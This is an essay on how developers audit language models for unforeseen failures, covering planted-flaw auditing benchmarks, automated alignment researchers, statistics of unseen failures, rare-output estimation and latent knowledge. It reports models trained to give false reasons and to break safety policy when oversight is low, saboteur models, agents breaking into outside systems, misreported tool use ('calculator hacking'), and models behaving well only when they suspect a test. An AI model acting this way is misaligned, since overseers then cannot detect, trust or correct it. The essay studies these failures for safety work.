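An agent that does well with a tool for reading activations might have done just as well without it by asking the model better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they designed an experiment to rule it out. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. In one scenario, a model is given ten pieces of information and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might use only the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

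A third of the models learned to state their real reasons, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give false reasons confidently. A model of the last kind might cite the user's authorisation as its reason although its decision depended on oversight. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with the results of an interpretability tool, and then had to predict that model's decisions in 90 other cases.

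Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *A*₀ be the best possible accuracy from the observed decisions and the model's explanation, and *A*₁ the best possible accuracy when the tool's results are available too. Then

0 ≤ *A*₁ − *A*₀ ≤ √(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information that the tool adds about the new decisions, measured in nats. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation and the examples already reveal everything that the tool does, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help at all.

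When models explained themselves honestly, agents that read the explanations predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly, more than with any interpretability tool. When the explanations were false, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% that agents achieved from the ten decisions alone. The best interpretability tool raised accuracy from 75.0% to 78.7% for these models, and from 75.0% to 79.7% for models that had learned no explanations. SAEs and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

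The tools that helped were based on gradients, which measure how much a model's decision would shift if the numbers representing one piece of information changed slightly. They therefore indicated which information the model was using, whereas the other tools mostly indicated what it had read. For example, a model that reads "logging: off" represents that fact whether or not its rule depends on logging. SAE features were no better than chance at distinguishing the information the model used from the rest.

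Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 variants but gained only one or two points and found no new kind of evidence. Pando's models are small and their rules are artificial, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger models. But an unforeseen failure is unlikely to be simpler than a rule based on at most four pieces of information.

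### Why the results differ

Internal tools succeeded in the auditing game, where conversation almost always failed, but conversation did best in AuditBench. One reason is that the agents had to find different things. A motive that a model has learned to conceal may be visible only in its activations, whereas an agent can find a behaviour that appears in some of the model's answers by choosing the right prompts. Pando's agents had to recover a precise rule, and knowing what information a model has detected helps little without knowing how that information affects its output.

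The form of the evidence also matters. An NLA can write that a behaviour is a known bias, and an agent can copy that statement into its report. An SAE gives the agent a list of features to interpret, and AuditBench's agents often misinterpreted such clues or ignored them. More capable agents might do better. Neither AuditBench nor Pando tested NLAs, so these experiments don't show whether NLAs would have beaten the conversational tools.

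Another difference could matter more for unforeseen failures. The target model in the auditing game was trained on documents describing its own flaw, as were the AuditBench models on which internal tools helped most, so the tools had a ready-made concept to find. The training data will seldom describe a failure that arises by accident. Such a failure may still draw on a concept the model already has, as emergent misalignment drew on GPT-4o's "toxic persona". If it doesn't, the AuditBench models trained on conversations are probably a better guide, and internal tools helped little with those.

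### Automated researchers who need a benchmark

AI agents have been more successful at fixing failures that researchers can already measure. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and receives a score. Five agents work on a failure in parallel and share their results. For each benchmark, the score depends on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method has closed:

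(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, including on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, these methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

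These agents do not look for new failures. Anthropic acknowledges in its full report that they have nothing to optimise without benchmarks, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Before anyone discovered emergent misalignment, an automated researcher could have spent weeks improving sycophancy scores without testing how training on insecure code affects a model.

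Automated researchers could still reduce the damage from an unforeseen failure by shortening the time needed to fix it, but they would not shorten the time before somebody notices it. Their ideas also stayed close to the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of one known technique. This is sensible when the known technique works, but it is a reason to doubt that similar agents would readily think of a failure nobody has described.

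### Somebody imagined every flaw

In the auditing game, AuditBench and Pando, researchers chose a flaw, planted it and checked whether an agent could find it. They needed a known answer to measure success, but this meant that somebody had already imagined every flaw and could describe it in a sentence. None was therefore a third-degree failure, one for which no concept exists. Most of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, are also familiar from ordinary models, so an agent can guess some of them from general knowledge.

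Scoring can even count a real discovery as a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks before planting new ones, and they acknowledge that agents may report the existing ones. If an agent used its ten guesses on real problems nobody had known about, the grader would record a failure.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Anthropic also notes that it used the same auditing game to develop and test its 2025 agents, so they might have become good at that game without becoming good at investigation.

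Failure in these tests is therefore more informative than success. An agent that cannot find a flaw when it knows one exists and has ten guesses will probably do no better when it doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An agent that succeeds has shown that it can test ideas and recognise a familiar kind of flaw.

### Designing a fair test

The auditor should not know in advance whether a model is flawed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. Petri had produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. The auditor had two hours and classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32.

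Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them, partly because even the two harmless models behaved erratically. The auditor found the other saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful, which suggests that a search for unforeseen failures should keep the strangest individual results rather than rely on averages. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and the auditor knew to look for sabotage, so this was a search for a known kind of failure.

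Testing auditors on flaws that nobody designed would remove that advantage. Organisers could fine-tune dozens of models on unusual but apparently harmless data, without trying to produce any particular flaw. A separate team would study the models at length, record any unexpected behaviour and keep its findings secret. Auditors would then receive a mixture of models with and without unexpected behaviour and submit their own findings. The model trained on insecure code would have been ideal for this test before its behaviour became public knowledge. This design is expensive because most of the models may turn out to be unremarkable.

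Back-tests take less work because they use discoveries that people have already made. Anthropic's report on automated researchers proposes training a forecaster to predict the failures of one generation of models from what was known about the previous generation. Researchers could test an auditing agent in the same way, by giving it GPT-4o trained on insecure code and only the research available before the effects of that training were discovered. Other cases could include the goblins and the replies in Russian. The set should also include training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so that the agent can't assume every case contains a surprise.

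Hindsight can influence a back-test in several ways. An AI model that has read about emergent misalignment may recognise the case, so the auditor must be a model whose training data predates the discovery, which will usually make it less capable. Using Sonnet 4.6 in the NLA experiment was a limited version of this precaution. Researchers would also have to fix their tools, layers and prompts without using the discovery. OpenAI's original search for the toxic persona feature would not meet this standard, since its questions came from the discovery.

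Developers could avoid leaks altogether by having agents make dated predictions before each release and comparing them with the failures people report over the following year. The answers would not exist yet, so no agent could have read them. However, results would arrive slowly, and nobody could credit a correct prediction of a failure that remained undiscovered.

Each of these tests needs a limit on the number of predictions and a way to measure lucky guesses. Suppose an agent submits ten predictions for each of 20 models and correctly identifies the surprise in eight of them. Researchers could check each list against the surprise in a different model. If six of the 20 mismatched lists still include a correct prediction, the agent probably succeeded mostly by listing common failures. Running the agent without access to the models would provide a similar check.

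Researchers also need to establish that a seemingly surprising result was unexpected, as Evans's team did with its survey of experts. A fair test could give the experts and the agent the same information and the same number of predictions, with the most credit going to failures that the agent found but no expert had listed.

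## Estimating what a search has missed

When an auditing agent finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe, or the agent may not have looked hard enough. Statistical methods can estimate what a search has missed, and ecologists use some of them to estimate how many species a survey failed to find. These methods give useful bounds on a model's failures if the tests resemble real use and somebody recognises each failure that occurs.

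### No failures in *n* trials

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* sessions can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service that handles 10 million sessions a day could have 3,000 failures a day without exceeding that limit. The tester would need 30 million clean sessions to lower the limit to one failure a day. In the test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026, its models had broken into outside systems about once in 23,500 runs. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about a 65% chance of containing no break-ins.

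Tests are often not independent, which makes the real limit higher. In an Anthropic auditor's search for saboteurs, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seed instructions. If all 2,100 had been clean, the rule would have put the failure rate below 1 in 700. But if conversations from the same seed nearly always turn out alike, the transcripts amount to only about 700 independent trials, and the limit is about 1 in 230.

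### Kinds of failure seen only once

A search that finds some failures also gives a clue to how many kinds it has missed. The method comes from codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where the statistician I. J. Good worked on it with Alan Turing. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, Good published it in 1953. If *f*₁ kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in *n* sessions, the share of future sessions that will show a kind not yet seen is about

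*f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, imagine running one more session. It shows a new kind only if that kind appears once in all *n* + 1 sessions and the one appearance comes last. The sessions are in random order, so a kind that appears once is equally likely to appear in any of the *n* + 1 places. *Forking* (2026) states this as an exact identity:

Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> = (expected number of kinds seen once in *n* + 1 sessions) / (*n* + 1)

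Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of sessions that show kind *i*, and (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that kind *i* did not appear in the first *n* sessions. Sessions without a failure count as one very common kind.

A second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of unseen kinds. If *f*₂ kinds have appeared exactly twice, the number still unseen is at least about

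*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If testers examine 10,000 sessions and find 12 kinds of failure once each and 6 kinds twice each, the first formula gives about 0.12% (12/10,000) as the share of sessions that would show a kind of failure they have not seen. At 10 million sessions a day, that is about 12,000 sessions daily. Chao's formula gives at least 12 unseen kinds (144/12).

The 0.12% is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are. For 10,000 sessions, it places the estimate within about 5.1 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful for a share this small. A standard approximation gives a more helpful range of about 0.02% to 0.22%, or 2,400 to 21,600 sessions a day.

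The number of unseen kinds is harder to estimate. The 0.12% could come from 12 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 sessions, or from 1,200 kinds that each occur once in a million. Chao's formula gives the right number on average if all kinds are equally common, and otherwise underestimates it. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) uses the formula to estimate how much of a musical repertoire's vocabulary is missing from a collection, and treats the result as a minimum for this reason.

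Testers who use the formula first have to decide what counts as one kind of failure, just as musicologists have to decide what corresponds to a species. If the testers in the example group their 12 single failures into six broader kinds, each seen twice, *f*₁ becomes zero and so do both estimates, although the model has not changed. Anthropic regards its models' break-ins as severe cases of recklessness and biased reasoning, so by its classification they added no new kinds of failure. Somebody who classified failures by what the model did, such as uploading malicious software to a public registry, would have counted several new kinds.

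### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so harmful that a developer needs to know whether they occur once in a billion sessions. Ordinary sampling cannot distinguish that rate from zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, studied how to estimate such rates with far fewer samples. They call the problem low probability estimation and define it as finding

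Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1]

where *x* is an input drawn at random from a specified distribution, *M*(*x*) is the model's output, and *C* is a test that returns 1 if the output has the property of interest.

Wu and Hilton tested three small language models on eight types of artificial prompt, such as strings of random Spanish words. They estimated how often a model gave a particular token the highest score. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates, and chose tokens that scored highest between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

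Importance sampling methods draw prompts from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more likely, then correct the estimate for the change. If each triggering prompt is 10,000 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original, each hit counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. An output that occurs once in a million ordinary prompts would then occur in 1% of the altered ones, giving about 655 hits in 65,536 attempts. Dividing the hits by 10,000 and then by the number of attempts recovers the rate of one in a million.

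The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a triggering prompt. Its best version splits each activation near the end of the model into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. For example, a token might rank highest only when both parts are unusually large, and each part might be that large in one prompt in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 prompts would then contain six or seven examples of each, but probably none of both together. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 43 would produce the token, so the estimated probability is one in 100 million.

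Both families did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can fail if triggering prompts are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase could similarly defeat a search for triggers. This is a reason to keep working on activation extrapolation, even though it did worse in these experiments.

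Wu and Hilton also used the true rates, which a developer would not have, to adjust each method's raw estimates, partly because some estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for this adjustment with a new scoring formula that gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. Their new estimation method starts with a set of activations and works in stages, each time keeping the activations closest to producing the target token and making varied copies of them. If one activation in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated rate is one in a billion.

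Which method is best depends on which mistakes matter more. Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate *q* of a true rate *p* is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Parulekar and Liu found that their method was more accurate in two of the three models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the activation method for that reason.

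These experiments are far from a search for unforeseen behaviour, because they concern single tokens, which a developer could block. The failures that matter usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) comes closer to studying such failures by estimating how often events occur in the text a model generates, including events as rare as one in a billion. It also notes that finding a prompt that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

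### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A model's worst answers in a small test can indicate how bad its answers will be in a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. A query that the model refuses on the first attempt may still produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts.

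A single run can be misleading. One of the Claude models that broke into real systems called off its attack. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it probably stopped the first time by luck.

To forecast the worst query in a large set, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

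The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the small test, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is, and then extends the line to rarer scores. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000, −log *p* is 8. If the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, −log *p* is 4. If −log *p* keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 14% and the worst of 100,000 about 37%.

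The team tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

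Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found cases where harmful answers were likely overall even though no single query was likely to produce one.

Forecasts based on ten queries depend heavily on which ten are sampled. The team extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a developer might have to extrapolate from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones. The small and large query sets came from the same source, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when users start asking for different things.

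### Tests that resemble real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to draw tests from real use. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it and replaces the old model's reply in each with one written by a new model. It then searches the new replies for failures and estimates how common they will be after release.

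Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur. It made similar predictions for other models in the series after their release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were around tenfold.

GPT-5.2 also had difficulty distinguishing replayed conversations from real ones, classifying 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. It classified nearly all tasks from conventional coding benchmarks as tests. If a model behaves well whenever it classifies a run as a test, only the other runs count toward the rule of three. If it classifies 96% of 10,000 clean runs as tests, 400 useful trials remain and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%.

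OpenAI says the method would have exposed "calculator hacking" before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this as a web search. This behaviour was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The result is good evidence that realistic conversations can bring out a failure that no test exists for, although OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it made the comparison.

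The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur about 50 times in 10 million messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million conversations.

Old conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model. In OpenAI's tests, imperfect simulation caused more of the forecasting error than changes in users' requests did, particularly in the worst forecasts. But these were successive models in one series, and a major new ability could change people's requests much more. A limit calculated for one version also does not apply to the next, because the model itself changes. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

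Tests should also be as long as real tasks, as OpenAI argues in its account of safeguards for long-running models. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so in about 0.1% of ten-step tests but about 39% of 5,000-step tasks. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so even thousands of short tests might not have revealed this behavior.

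### What a clean audit implies

Developers use clean results to argue that a model has no serious hidden flaw. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

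The value of the assessment depends on how likely it was to find such a flaw. If there was a 10% chance of a flaw beforehand and the assessment would find it 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If the assessment would find it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Developers can measure this detection rate only for flaws they plant.

The argument is stronger for pervasive misalignment than for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because testers have many chances to notice a flaw that shows up in most situations. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

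Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not a second search. METR has access to transcripts and employees in its separate investigation of the break-ins, so it has a better chance there of finding something that Anthropic missed.

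### Failures that nobody counts

A failure enters any of these calculations only if a person or an AI judge recognises it. If a judge recognises a share *s* of the failures it sees, the absence of alarms in *n* sessions puts the rate below about

3 / (*sn*).

For 10,000 sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% if the judge detects every failure and 0.06% if it detects half of them. If *s*, the share of failures the judge detects, is zero, the sessions can't limit the failure rate.

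Comparing the lists of failures found by two judges gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first judge finds 30 failures and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first judge's 30, or 60%. If the judges work independently, the second has probably found about 60% of all the failures. Since 24 is 60% of 40, the total is about 40. Together the judges have found 36, so about four remain. But AI judges that learned from similar writing may miss the same failures, which would make their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

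Adding more judges doesn't help with a third-degree failure, for which nobody yet has a concept. In the example with 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate of 0.12% covers only kinds that the testers would recognise if they saw them. If the model had a harmful habit in all 10,000 sessions but the testers regarded it as normal, the counts of 12 and 6 would stay the same. Testers can also miss something they have a concept for if they don't think to look for it. For example, before OpenAI added "goblin" to its checks, a conversation full of goblins would have counted as clean.

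Low probability estimation and the method of Jones and colleagues share this limitation more obviously, since both require the behaviour to be defined in advance. OpenAI's replays are better suited to finding unexpected behaviour because an AI auditor can look for behaviour outside the 20 listed kinds. However, the auditor still has to recognise that something is wrong, and OpenAI warns that detecting some failures depends on being able to read the model's reasoning.

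Testers can avoid part of the problem by counting situations instead of failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a system will meet situations for which it has too few examples, or none. A developer could estimate in a similar way how much of real use its tests have not covered, without having to recognise any failures. Somebody would still have to decide which situations count as different, and a model can fail in a situation that its developers have tested thousands of times.

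## Models that use concepts their interpreters lack

AI judges can overlook failures they do not recognise, and AI interpreters can similarly misread the reasoning behind a failure when it uses concepts they lack. Explanations use concepts that the explainer and the reader share, but some of a superhuman model's ability may come from concepts that neither of them has. An explanation of the model's reasoning must then omit those concepts or substitute the nearest familiar ones, and it may lose the detail that would have warned of a failure.

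Suppose a trading model distinguishes two kinds of market, but its interpreters call both of them volatile. The model buys cautiously in one kind and places orders that could crash the exchange in the other. The explanation "the model recognises a volatile market" would be true in both cases, so nobody could use it to predict which of the two the model was about to do.

People can understand a concept even if they have no word for it. English has no single word for *dépaysement*, but a short phrase conveys it. *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt, 2026) describes a party game in which players have about two minutes to convey a secret word using only 33 permitted words. They often succeed with everyday things such as chocolate or salt, but would probably struggle with "mortgage", which depends on loans, interest and ownership. A concept in a superhuman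 model might similarly depend on several others that people lack, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has fewer than 500 tokens to explain them all.

Language models learn mainly from human writing, so most of their concepts should be familiar. Unfamiliar concepts are a greater concern in abilities that a model learns by trial and error, because rewarding it for winning or answering correctly does not favour methods people would recognise.

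### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave this argument its strictest form in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast video and approve the actions if the diamond appears to stay in place. But if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look the same. A predictor that forecasts this video correctly probably represents the theft somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the model has it but does not output it.

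The obvious remedy is to train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the training answers for cases they understand. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor's activations imply about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

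If people label every training case correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. If they get 20 of 10,000 labels wrong, the direct translator disagrees with those 20 and the human simulator with none, so training slightly favours the simulator. The two reporters give different answers about the diamond only when something has fooled the people, such as the picture in front of the camera. Nobody can add such cases to the training data with the right labels, because nobody knows which cases they are.

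Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and try to imagine a situation in which each would fail. AI assistants could help people label harder cases, but the reporter could then learn to simulate a person with an assistant, and would still make that person's mistakes. They also consider penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning requires a lot. This works only if translating the predictor's concepts into human ones takes less computation than the simulation. Translation takes more computation the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, so the penalty might favour the simulator in the cases that matter.

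These are worst cases, so they show only that a method could fail. However, activation oracles resemble the reporter because they also learn from cases with known answers. NLAs avoid part of the problem because their main reward depends on rebuilding the activation rather than on agreeing with a person. But when Bazzani and Mossing used an AI judge to reduce confabulation, the judge rewarded claims it could verify from the text. A verbaliser could earn that reward by describing what any reader of the text would believe.

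### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn the concepts they lack. Chess is a good test of this because computers play far better than any person. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along a continuation it preferred with those along one it had rejected. They looked for directions, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored higher throughout, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

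They kept only candidate concepts that passed two tests. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then measured whether this version chose better moves in similar new positions. To check that a concept was novel, they extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from human games. The concept passed if the AlphaZero patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did.

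Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but not strong. With so few players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from getting used to this type of puzzle.

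The grandmasters learned from examples, without verbal explanation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but that it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was. Been Kim, one of the researchers, draws on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

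The teachability test discarded any concept that a weaker AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that were relatively close to existing knowledge. The least familiar concepts, which would worry a safety researcher most, were the most likely to be discarded. The researchers also had a clear standard for a good move, whereas someone who extracts an unfamiliar concept from a language model has no equivalent standard for whether it is dangerous.

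According to Newsroom America, the physicist Mario Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, which he calls a "dystopia of future science". He hopes other tools, possibly AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Schut and colleagues did something like this when they turned AlphaZero's play into puzzles that each covered one concept.

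### Coining words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for concepts that only one of them has. Their method adds a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the token produce the behaviour shown in a set of examples. They made one word that controlled answer length and another that made answers more varied.

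In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to define new words of this kind. They tested each definition by substituting it for the new word in a prompt and measuring whether the behaviour still appeared. Some definitions worked because they contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in the same way. A model can therefore interpret a plain English explanation differently from a human reader, which is a problem for NLAs because their reconstructor is a model.

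People who are given a new word for a model's concept still have to learn the concept, just as someone who hears the word "quark" still has to learn some physics to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues also began with behaviours they could name, such as brevity. To use the method on an unknown concept, researchers would first need to find a candidate direction, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the method used on AlphaZero. People could then learn the word from examples, as the grandmasters learned concepts from puzzles, and start to notice when the concept appeared. Researchers would still have to choose which of many thousands of directions were worth naming.

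### Convergence between models

Some researchers doubt that capable models will have very foreign concepts, because all models have to represent the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Quanta Magazine returned to the idea in January 2026, asking whether vision and language models are at all alike internally. tsogt concludes that the hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones. If so, developers could use a trusted older model to interpret an untrusted newer one.

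Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures and the language models captions for the same pictures. For each picture-caption pair, they found the nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other pairs with the most similar activations. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. If the models share two out of ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.2.

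More capable language models were more closely aligned with vision models, which supports the hypothesis. But the highest alignment score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. If there were 1,000 items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects important differences.

Even if all capable models converged on the same representations, weaker models might still be unable to interpret them. Huh and colleagues found that strong vision models resembled one another, while weak ones differed from the strong models and from each other. This suggests that the best interpreter of a superhuman model would be another superhuman model, which developers may have no more reason to trust. The work on AlphaZero is more encouraging because a weaker version learned some of the stronger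 version's concepts from examples.

A person still has to understand the interpreter's report. Even an NLA's verbaliser, which starts with the same concepts as the model it explains, may be unable to put them into words. If readers lack one of those concepts, making the verbaliser more similar to the model would not give it to them.

### Effects that people can describe

People can often recognise harm without understanding the reasoning that led to it. Somebody who has just lost to a chess program can see the checkmate even if the winning plan makes no sense to them. The worst harms developers worry about, such as deaths, thefts and models copying themselves to outside computers, can also be described in familiar terms. In the break-ins by Claude and OpenAI's models, the victims' security staff would have understood at once what had happened.

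This is a good reason to think that few serious failures will remain indescribable for long, but it helps less with anticipating them. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and chemists realised only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Any doctor in 1930 could have described skin cancer, one of the harms of a thinner ozone layer. But nobody could have used that description to predict the danger, because the chemistry linking refrigerants to skin cancer was unknown.

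A harm can also stay hidden even when people can describe it. In the vault example, testers can easily ask whether somebody has stolen the diamond. The difficulty is getting the reporter to answer truthfully, as a direct translator would.

### Checking a proof and checking a disposition

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis although hardly anyone could follow it. A computer had checked every step, so the author's concepts and honesty did not matter. If models could supply similar proofs of their own good behaviour, people would not need to understand their reasoning.

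Safety claims usually concern a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The claim might be

for every input *x*, the output *M*(*x*) is not harmful.

Proving this would require a definition of "harmful" that is precise enough for a computer to check and includes an output's effects on the world. Nobody has such a definition for an unknown unknown. Testing does not establish the claim either.

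A single counterexample can refute it, however. Suppose an AI interpreter, reasoning in ways that nobody follows, concludes that a model will leak passwords when a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. The developer can test this by entering the phrase. If passwords appear, the interpreter was right, whatever its concepts or motives. If the interpreter instead concludes that the model has no flaws, the developer has no comparable test to run. Developers can therefore use interpreters more capable than themselves to find flaws, which requires much less trust than accepting a report that there are none.

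This works only when a demonstration is possible and people recognise the result as a flaw. A developer cannot safely demonstrate that a model would release a pathogen, and the model may detect a simulation. If the harm takes years to appear or looks like good advice, people might run the demonstration and see nothing wrong.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, a public dispute began over how foreign a model's contents are. SAEs exist because most researchers believed that single neurons were too muddled to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the evidence that neurons were muddled, challenged this view on October 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

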